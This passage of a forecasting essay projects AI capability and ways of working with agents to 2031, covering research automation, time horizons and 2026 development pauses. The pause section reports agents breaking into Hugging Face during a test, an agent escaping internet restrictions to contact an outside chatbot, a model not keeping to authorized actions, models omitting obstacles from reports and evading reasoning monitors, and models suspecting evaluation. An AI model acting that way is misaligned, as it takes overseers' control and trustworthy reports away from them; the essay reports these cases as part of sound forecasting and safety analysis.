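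The time horizon would then grow about 1.85 times as fast as before for the same growth in compute. On the fading spending path, compute grows at about 60% of its old rate, so the two effects nearly cancel. The horizon would double every six and a half months, close to the long-run trend of seven. This would require almost fully automated research, and with $\lambda = 1$ the speed-up would take about two years to take full effect.

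Better AI can also earn more money, which buys more compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops add to the research loop, so the whole system can accelerate even if the research loop alone is too weak. With the research loop at 0.64, the economic loops would have to contribute another 0.36 to reach the threshold of 1. Nobody has measured them well enough to know whether they do, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger ones to work more slowly.

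### What a point of capability gives back

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress becomes self-sustaining if one extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

Each new point of progress from better methods has required about 15% more research effort than the one before, because research effort has roughly tripled every year while better methods have added about 7 points a year ($\ln 3 / 7 \approx 0.157$). If each new point increases research effort by more than that, progress can sustain itself. Using the three Llama fits from the chapter on capability instead gives values between 12% and 16%, so this estimate is more robust than the product above.

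The return is harder to estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. In a later survey, Anthropic engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. If those 16 points account for the whole gain, the return is 9% per point ($4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply a return of 2–4% per point.

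An average over 16 points can hide a rising return, though. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain had come with the last four points, each of those points would have returned 19%, enough to pass the threshold. In a research note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The same paper also uses research budgets to estimate the return. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a factor of 0.15–0.3, based on a 2023 study of how well a more capable model substitutes for running more copies. Even with a factor of 0.3, running AI researchers would have to take up half of the research budget for the condition to hold.

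OpenAI is far from that but moving toward it quickly. An OpenAI chart that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from about $50 in April to $600 in late August. If 2,000 researchers each spent $600 on 250 working days a year, the total would be $300 million, about 3% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025. Five more doublings, with the rest of the budget unchanged, would raise that share to around half.

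### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude had led. Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

Those findings are compatible. If the 26% had taken no time and the rest had gone no faster, the whole would have taken 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to lead a representative half of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff moved from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of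 code per day as in 2024, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Progress less than doubled, which suggests that writing code rarely held the research up.

METR's later estimate that progress inside Anthropic had sped up 1.9 times is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's position. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi points out that METR's report came out only days before Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for accelerating AI research, and argues that Anthropic could not be confident in that decision when METR considered a factor of up to 3 possible. METR's estimate concerned a stronger internal model, although thezvi thinks the two are close. If AI use caused 80% of the extra speed, as METR tentatively suggested, AI use alone sped up progress about 1.7 times. So Anthropic may have been right that the speed-up was below its threshold, but too confident about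 it.

In his September essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam saw no acceleration at OpenAI, reading the company's data on its agents' real research tasks as flat. The October data support this reading less well, since the agents had become better at long tasks. But their 80% horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, had barely changed. A researcher can't leave an agent to work unchecked if it fails half the time, so Naam's reading still holds for unchecked work.

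thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The tests ask models to find out why OpenAI experiments failed, to write faster chip programs and to improve small models within a fixed budget. One of them is NanoGPT, in which the model has to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy, and thezvi calls the jump in the score huge.

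NanoGPT also shows how hard such gains are to interpret. People have made its training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each 1% speedup took them about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. According to The Decoder, six earlier models made only small contributions when METR gave them up to $10,000 each to improve an already optimized version. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. In this model, a new agent makes every improvement it can, and then progress slows until a more capable one arrives.

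Cunningham and colleagues call these episodes growth spurts. If training has two steps that each take half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total compute needed falls only to 50.5% of its original level. Overall efficiency slightly less than doubles, and further improvements to that step would save almost no compute. The researchers expect the biggest boosts where results are easy to check. The ECI also leans toward checkable work such as mathematics and code, so a spurt could raise the index well before it had much effect on ordinary office work.

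### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On August 7, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI defines these as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a goal. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release while it secured its research environments. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28.

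On August 31, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted cyber evaluations by outside testers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

OpenAI made a broader stop in late September, after an agent in one of its training runs got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

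OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. But according to thezvi's account of the system card, the new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

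OpenAI's customers got a successor to GPT-6 Astra between two and seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have appeared. The amount of training time lost is less certain. It was at least the two weeks in August, and it can't have been much more than two months in total, because OpenAI had to train, test and release GPT-6.2 by mid-November. One month is a reasonable central estimate. At 14 ECI points a year, that is a little over one point.

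Even that point probably won't be missing in 2031. Chips kept arriving during the pauses, and later research will use so many more of them that the lost work will make little difference. On the fading path with $\lambda = 1$, a month of experiments in late 2026 accounts for about 0.1% of all the experimental compute used by the end of 2031, compared with about 7% for a month in late 2031. For a question about released models, a company that withholds its best system just before the deadline will affect the answer more than everything that happened in 2026.

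### Who would have to stop

If one developer stops, this delays frontier progress by no more than that developer's lead, because the runner-up soon passes it. No lead since GPT-4's has lasted much longer than three months, so a year-long pause at OpenAI alone would badly hurt the company but barely slow progress in the best models.

If all the leading American developers stopped together, they could delay frontier progress by at most their lead over the best Chinese open-weight model, about four months, plus the time followers would need to start finding advances of their own. A delay of years would require rules that also bind the followers.

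In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Of these measures, the evaluators would slow development the least. Coordinated pacing would slow it more, but it would remove the main reason not to pause, which is that a rival will use the time to get ahead. Binding rules would go further, since a company could not drop out when its lead was at stake. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

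There are good reasons to expect pauses to stay short. Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported in February that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* remarks that Anthropic has kept releasing stronger models since its chief executive suggested slowing down and proposed a safety law. Developers also owe large sums for compute whether or not they train on it. President Trump has said he will never "stifle" AI.

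Safety work could make pauses longer. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* quotes Anthropic's warning that its newest models suspect more often than any of its other recent models that they are being evaluated, which makes it harder to judge how they will behave in real use. A company that can't trust its tests may need more than a few weeks to be confident that a model is safe. An accident that hurt many people would also change the politics quickly. Local opposition is already slowing data center construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects canceled in the first quarter of 2026.

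### A probability and a size

The fading path reached an ECI of about 224 at the end of 2031, with roughly 7 of the 11 points gained each year coming from better methods. AI-run research mostly speeds up the gains from better methods. A pause lowers the final ECI by about 0.9 points for each month that the best released model is still behind schedule at the deadline. The probabilities below are judgments, which forecasters can replace with their own.

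| Influence | What happens | Probability | Change in ECI, end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run research | No more help than recent trends already include | 50% | 0 |
| AI-run research | Methods improve 1.5 times as fast from 2027 | 35% | +18 |
| AI-run research | Research is almost fully automated from 2029, and methods improve 2.75 times as fast | 15% | +37 |
| Pauses | Short ones only, one month behind at the deadline | 75% | −1 |
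| Pauses | A coordinated halt, six months behind | 20% | −6 |
| Pauses | Binding international rules, two years behind | 5% | −22 |

The 15% has some outside support. In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, superforecasters gave a median probability of 8%, and experts 20%, that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about automation, however, and automated research can still slow down if the feedback loop is weak. A reader who takes self-sustaining acceleration seriously would need to add a row for it, with a gain too large for the index to measure.

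If all other causes give the forecast of 224 a standard deviation of 15 points, the chance of reaching 240 is 14%. Combining every research row with every pause row raises that chance to 35%, and leaving out the pauses would raise it from there only to 40%. Adding the average shift of 9 points to 224 gives 32%, which is too low because using the average removes the chance of a large jump.

The two influences probably aren't independent, although this calculation treats them as if they were. Systems that can run AI research are also the ones most likely to escape their restrictions, so long pauses should have a higher probability in the rows where AI research goes fastest. The trend of 14 points a year already includes whatever coding agents contributed up to September 2026. The first research row is there so that forecasters don't add the agents' full effect and count that contribution twice.

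## Forecasting how people will work with AI systems

Even with a perfect forecast of the ECI for 2031, we would not know whether people will be typing questions into a chat window or leaving agents to work alone for a week. Since 2020 the main way of using language models has changed twice, and a third change is under way. More compute helped each time, but the timing often depended on other causes.

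### From completion to chat to agents

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, continued whatever text a user typed. To get a summary, a user had to write text that a summary would naturally follow, and a plain request could produce a list of similar requests.

Scale had made GPT-3 fluent, but a new training method made models follow instructions. OpenAI had people write and rank answers, then trained models to produce the kind that people ranked highly. In early 2022, the company reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many.

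ChatGPT followed in November 2022, using a model from a series that had finished training early that year. Much of what it added was product design. People could ask a question on a free web page, read the answer and ask again. You and Bye report that OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022, including ChatGPT's first month, and reached an annualized $1 billion in 2023. GPT-4, a more capable model released in March 2023, must have contributed to that growth. So training and design started the move to chat, and scale then helped it spread.

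Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, but the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis dates the turning point for coding agents to November, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. It was better at finishing long jobs and cost a third as much as the previous Opus model. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew ninefold in 2025, an average of 73% a quarter, and then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. By April, according to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's business customers were spending more on agents than on ChatGPT.

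The improved model and the lower price arrived together, so we can't separate their effects using revenue. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from scale, because Anthropic doesn't publish its training compute. But the agent had modest use in the nine months before November, which suggests that a well-designed agent has limited appeal until its model can do the work.

In an early example of the change from one agent to many, one engineer used about 50 agent workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to another programming language. Ports suit this approach unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do, automatic tests can compare the two, and the work splits into many files. Price matters more here than in the earlier changes, since 50 agents use about 50 times as many tokens as one. Prices are falling. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's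 claim that Sol, the cheaper of its two November models, beat September's GPT-6 Astra on everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost.

### A procedure for dating a mode

The three changes suggest a way to forecast the next one:

1. Describe the mode by features that an outsider could observe, such as who starts the work and where a person checks it.
2. List what the mode needs in task length, reliability, speed, cost, access rights and cheap checking.
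3. Estimate when each need will be met, from a trend where there is one and by judgment where there isn't.
4. Take the latest of these dates.
5. Add time for people to adopt the mode.

The latest date is the right one to use because a way of working with AI can't spread until all its essential requirements are met. In 2022 the last requirement to be met was a product that anyone could use, and in 2025 it was a model good enough for the product.

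When a way of working with AI requires several developments with uncertain dates, the latest of their central estimates will usually be too early a forecast for having them all. Suppose AI systems have a 50% chance of handling long enough tasks by mid-2028 and a 50% chance of having suitable access rights by then. If the two are independent, the chance of having both by then is only 25%, and a third such requirement would reduce it to 12.5%. It's safer to combine the probabilities than to compare single dates.

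Spending on compute affects task length, speed and cost. It does little for access rights, which depend on managers, security staff and lawyers.

### Handing over a 40-hour task

In this mode, a person writes a brief for a job that would take a skilled colleague a working week. The agent does the job with the company's usual files and tools, and nobody looks at the work until it is finished. If four out of five jobs must succeed, the agent needs an 80% time horizon of 40 hours.

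A horizon of $H$ hours must double $\log_2(40/H)$ times to reach 40 hours. The best 80% horizon in May 2026 was about 3.1 hours, slightly below the 4 hours on Naam's chart. That leaves $\log_2(40/3.1) \approx 3.7$ doublings. The top row of the table shows when the horizon would reach 40 hours if it doubled every 4, 7 or 14 months. The 4-month and 7-month figures are the recent and long-run trends from the chapter on task length, and the 14-month figure is the long-run trend with compute growth halved.

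| Starting 80% horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours, May 2026 | August 2027 | July 2028 | September 2030 |
| 6 hours, November 2026 (estimate) | October 2027 | June 2028 | January 2030 |
| 16 minutes, October 2026 (OpenAI's own work) | March 2029 | End of 2030 | 2035 |

The six-hour estimate comes from METR's November update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task lengths double every 3.6 months. If that week is a 50% horizon, like METR's headline figures, the 80% horizon is probably around six hours, for reasons given below, so the newer data hardly change the dates for the two faster rates.

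The 16 minutes is Naam's adjusted figure for real research work at OpenAI, and using it shifts the dates by years. Naam notes that a specialist might finish METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people whose hours METR counts. An employer who wants to replace a week of an experienced employee's time should count that employee's hours, so the bottom row is the better guide. The top rows are more useful for self-contained jobs with clear instructions and automatic tests. Even the bottom row may be optimistic, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI barely rose between March and October.

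September 2030 would be late for a self-contained job, because that date assumes compute growth halved in May 2026, which didn't happen. If growth halves in January 2028 instead, the July 2028 date slips by about six months, to January 2029.

Cost might delay this mode, but speed is unlikely to, since agents already write code and documents much faster than people. Suppose the first model that can do the job costs $10,000 per attempt, while the colleague's week costs $3,000. If the cost of a fixed capability keeps falling by a factor of 5–10 each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the agent becomes cheaper than the colleague after six to nine months.

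80% reliability is good enough when the AI system's work is quick to check. If a person spends 2 hours on the brief for a 40-hour job and 4 hours checking the result, and has to redo every failed job from scratch, the average job takes 2 + 4 + 0.2 × 40 = 14 hours of human time, a saving of 26 hours. At 50% reliability the average is 26 hours, and at 95% it is 8. This assumes that the person recognizes every failure. If they miss one failure in four at 80% reliability, 5% of all jobs go out with serious faults, which might be acceptable for an internal report but not for a payment system.

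Forecasters have no trend to extrapolate for access rights. An agent that works alone for a week needs standing permission to read files, run programs and perhaps spend money. After the incidents behind the 2026 pauses, many companies will want proof that it stays within those limits. For self-contained software jobs, where tests exist and a company can give the agent an isolated copy of its code, agents could have the access they need by the time the models are good enough. In a hospital or a bank, access may well be the last requirement to be met.

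### Why stricter reliability comes later

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained the gap between 50% and 80% horizons with a simple model. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, and one failure ruins the whole task. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

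$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 \approx 32\%$ of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten. With horizons doubling every seven months, agents reach 80% reliability at a given task length about a year after they reach 50%, and 99% about four years after.

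METR's measurements often show a wider gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though both doubled at nearly the same rate. The estimates below all use METR's older task set. The second pair for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems. The figures for GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread that relays METR's results.

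| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | – | – | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first estimate | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as reported in 2026 | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% |

Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. Someone who followed only the 50% horizon would have expected a large change in what people could safely delegate. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is noisy, as the two estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show, so the low ratio for Opus 4.5 may be partly due to chance. But a ratio of 9% instead of 32% delays 80% reliability by 1.8 doublings, or about a year if each doubling takes seven months.

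Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $k$ sets how the risk of failure changes during the task. The risk is constant when $k = 1$ and falls over time when $k$ is below 1. Hamilton found values of $k$ around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is $0.322^{1/0.6} \approx 15\%$ of the 50% horizon, so METR's 50% horizon of one working week corresponds to the 80% horizon of six hours in the table of dates.

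The curve with $k = 0.6$ also fits Claude Mythos Preview better than a constant failure rate does. An 80% horizon of 3.1 hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 20 hours on this curve and under 10 hours with a constant failure rate. METR estimated that the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours.

The choice of curve makes an even bigger difference to a 40-hour job. An agent with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours would finish it about 6% of the time if the failure rate is constant and about 35% of the time if $k$ is 0.6. The uncertainty is worse at 99% reliability. Ord compares Hamilton's curve with the one METR uses, which fits the data slightly better, and finds that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Forecasts therefore shouldn't give a precise date for when agents will be able to do work that needs such reliability.

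*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a falling failure rate doesn't necessarily mean agents become safer to leave alone as a job goes on. Suppose half of all tasks are hard and make agents fail early, and the other half are easy. Most of the agents still running after several hours will be working on easy tasks, so the failure rate across all tasks falls the longer agents run, even if it is constant within each task.

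Running the same task several times helps separate the two explanations. If each task has its own constant failure rate, and hard and easy tasks are equally common at every length, the chance that two runs of a task of length $t$ both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task of length $2t$. In METR's older data, the five frontier models succeeded on both runs more often than this predicts. Zhao says the risk of failure may rise during a task, or human time may be a poor measure of a task's difficulty for AI. The newer data are inconclusive, and the method relies on assumptions that nobody can verify with METR's data.

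When an AI agent repeats a task, it tends to get the same result. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs had the same outcome throughout, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore works less often than the success rate suggests. But people can learn which kinds of task an agent can do, and a company that gives agents only those tasks could reach 80% reliability on 40-hour tasks well before the average across all tasks reaches that level.

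Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which this happened to models that answer without reasoning first, while a Qwen3 model that did reason stayed fairly stable up to its 100th turn. Asking a model to reconsider doesn't reliably fix the problem, because it can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. A human check halfway through a long job might catch an error before the agent builds on it, but the job would no longer run fully unattended.

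### How much people delegate today

Two studies by Anthropic are the best evidence on how quickly people change the way they use models as the models improve. Anthropic sells the agent it studied and used its own model to classify much of the data, but some of the results would not help it sell the agent.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes three months earlier. METR had put the best Claude model's 50% horizon at nearly five hours, though the figures aren't directly comparable because horizons measure human working time. Even so, Anthropic thinks its models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

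The agent's longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. If capability alone had driven the growth, each release should have produced a jump. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent, tried more ambitious work and benefited from a better product. These turns then became somewhat shorter from mid-January, while the number of users doubled within weeks. An influx of beginners can make delegation appear to fall even if each user is delegating more.

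New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users apparently stop approving every action and watch for problems instead, which is already close to the supervision that longer tasks will require.

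I can roughly estimate how long adoption takes from the 750 sessions. The users in this comparison had signed up less than five months before the report, so the most experienced must have run about seven sessions per working day. At two a day, reaching the same point would take around a year and a half. Some of the difference may reflect who stays, since people who like delegating probably use an agent more. I would add six months for adoption by enthusiastic software developers and 18 months for ordinary ones. If the seven-month trend holds, unattended 40-hour jobs would then become ordinary for self-contained software work around January 2030.

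Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, with about five for novices at the task and 12 for experts. Novices verifiably succeeded in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level and above.

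Knowing the subject mattered more for success than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people outside software professions had verified success 29% of the time, compared with 34% for software professionals. That is encouraging for wider adoption, since many office workers know their own field well. The share of sessions spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20% between October and April.

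Still, adoption outside software is at an early stage. Nearly half of the agent actions that customers ran through Anthropic's API were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers can use tests to check much of an agent's work within minutes, while a lawyer or marketing manager usually has to read the result. In fields like law and marketing, a gap of two or three years between a capable model and ordinary use seems more realistic than 18 months, and some of these fields won't have adopted the 40-hour mode by the end of 2031.

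### Talking to an assistant that works the screen

In another possible mode, a person talks to an assistant while it operates ordinary office software. The person starts each task and corrects the assistant aloud, and can easily check its work by watching the screen. The tasks take minutes, which is already within AI systems' time horizon. Access is simpler because the assistant can use the person's own login.

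Speed is the main obstacle for AI agents that use computers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 72.7% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, while people completed 72.4%. But agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people, and each step took longer as the task went on. If a person does a job with 20 clicks in one minute, an agent would need 28 to 54 steps, so to keep up it would have to look at the screen, decide and click in one to two seconds each time.

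Conversation allows even less delay, because people notice a one-second pause. That leaves little time for the longer reasoning behind much recent progress, so a live assistant will probably use a smaller, faster model that trails the best one. Sol's results suggest that such a model may not be far behind on everyday tasks, though they are OpenAI's own claim and concern cost rather than response time.

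An assistant that matches human test scores may also still be too unreliable for everyday work. One that gets more than a quarter of its tasks wrong would frustrate users, even if people do no better on the same unfamiliar test, because people rarely fail at jobs they do every day in their own software. There is no good trend for delays or for performance on such routine work, so any date is a judgment. Useful live screen work in common programs seems likely by 2028, with regular use by many office workers a year or two later. More spending should help, since faster chips and spare capacity both reduce delays.

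### Assistants that start tasks themselves

Some agents already begin work without a request. In its February study, Anthropic had Claude rate groups of similar agent actions for autonomy and risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine checks of a computer system's health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Watching email and alerting staff to urgent messages scored 7.5 and 1.7. Because these tasks are short, agents can work this way without being able to complete long ones.

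An AI assistant that monitors messages needs very good judgment about when to act, because even a low error rate can be intolerable when it makes hundreds of small decisions. Suppose it reads 200 messages a day, two of which call for action. If it wrongly acts on 1% of the other 198, it starts about two unwanted tasks a day, as many as it should have started. At 0.1%, it makes such a mistake about once a week.

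We can't tell from METR's horizons whether models are that reliable. If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a constant failure rate, its 99.9% horizon is about 80 seconds of human work, long enough to sort an email. On the curve with $k = 0.6$, the 99.9% horizon is one second.

Product design can get around part of this problem. An assistant that drafts a reply and waits for approval does little damage when it is wrong, and approving the draft takes the user a few seconds. Anthropic found that people appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of agent actions, and that only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Assistants that prepare work unasked could therefore become common in 2027 or 2028, as soon as office software offers them by default. Whether they are allowed to send messages to strangers, sign contracts or move money without approval depends on liability and access rights, and broad use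 of assistants in this way looks unlikely before 2031.

### One person and fifty agents

The mode used for the Bun port extends beyond single long tasks. Osmani, who ranks products by how independently their agents work, describes its most advanced form in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*. In that form, a coordinating program assigns jobs from a list to agents, and a person steps in only when something fails.

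The supervisor's attention limits the size of such a team. If each agent works for $T$ minutes between check-ins and each check-in takes $a$ minutes, one person can keep

$$N = 1 + \frac{T}{a}$$

agents busy. At five minutes per check-in, 50 agents must each work for about four hours before they need help. With runs of 45 minutes, one person can supervise ten. Automatic tests raise the number because most results then need no human check. Questions from the agents lower it, and Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

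Teams also need a way to catch bad parts before combining them. If a job has 50 parts and each succeeds 95% of the time, all 50 succeed only 8% of the time, assuming failures are independent. In a software port, teams can use tests to find which parts to redo. Finding the bad parts would be much harder in a 50-chapter market study, where an early misjudgment could affect every chapter without failing any test.

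Chips limit teams more than any other mode. Epoch AI has estimated that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once. Even if all of them worked in teams of 50, with one supervisor per team, they would need only 0.7 to 3.4 million supervisors. On the fading spending path, the world's stock of compute grows about 11-fold between the end of 2027 and the end of 2031, which raises the range to roughly 7 to 39 million supervisors. Flat spending would allow 3 to 15 million.

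The number of agents isn't the same as the number of workers, however. *How Many Digital Workers Could Future AI Deploy?*, from Fighter's World, discusses an earlier Epoch AI estimate that divides the tokens OpenAI produces in a day by the number a person would process. The median was 7.4 million digital workers for OpenAI alone, with a range from 0.4 to about 300 million. By this measure, one running agent may count as many workers, because it can produce far more text in an hour than a person. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* likewise expected a leading company to run about a million AI copies by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed.

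Capacity also depends on the chips' memory and the links between them, as well as arithmetic speed, because agents reread long histories of their own work. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and hardware, now measures how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. That measure should help forecasters estimate agent capacity more accurately than raw chip numbers do.

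In June, *The Epoch Brief* summarized an analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, who found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month, which can't last long for any large group of users. If chips stay scarce, teams of agents will go first to people whose time is expensive and whose work has good tests. Many software developers could be supervising small teams of agents by 2028. Teams of 50 will probably remain a specialist's tool until the early 2030s, and a fall in AI investment would delay their wider use more than that of any other mode considered here.

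## Scoring past forecasts and assembling one for 2031

Some past forecasts of AI progress based on spending can now be checked. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would be able to afford to train a transformative AI system, and Tom Davidson later made a similar forecast. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found both of them close on how much companies would spend and how much compute a dollar would buy. But Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7 and 200% to a factor of 243, so this error alone would make a forecast of effective compute 65 times too low.

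Cotra had taken the rate mainly from a study of an image-recognition task on which researchers had already found the easy improvements. She had also called the rate her least certain input. The forecast of capability was wrong even though the forecast of the data center boom was good.

### A year of benchmark forecasts

The largest set of scored short-term forecasts comes from an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records on earlier questions). Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the panel's forecasts from late 2025. Benjamin Todd joined that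 panel and scored himself along with everyone else in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench (machine learning problems), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
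| AI Digest survey | Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified (software fixes), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (programming), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |

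The survey's respondents forecast benchmark results well, and those who explained their forecasts had often extended earlier trends. They were worse at forecasting consequences. OpenAI rated its models' risks by area, and the median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for hacking would rise, 30% for chemical and biological weapons, and 65% for autonomy. All three ratings rose, which gives these forecasts an average squared error of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

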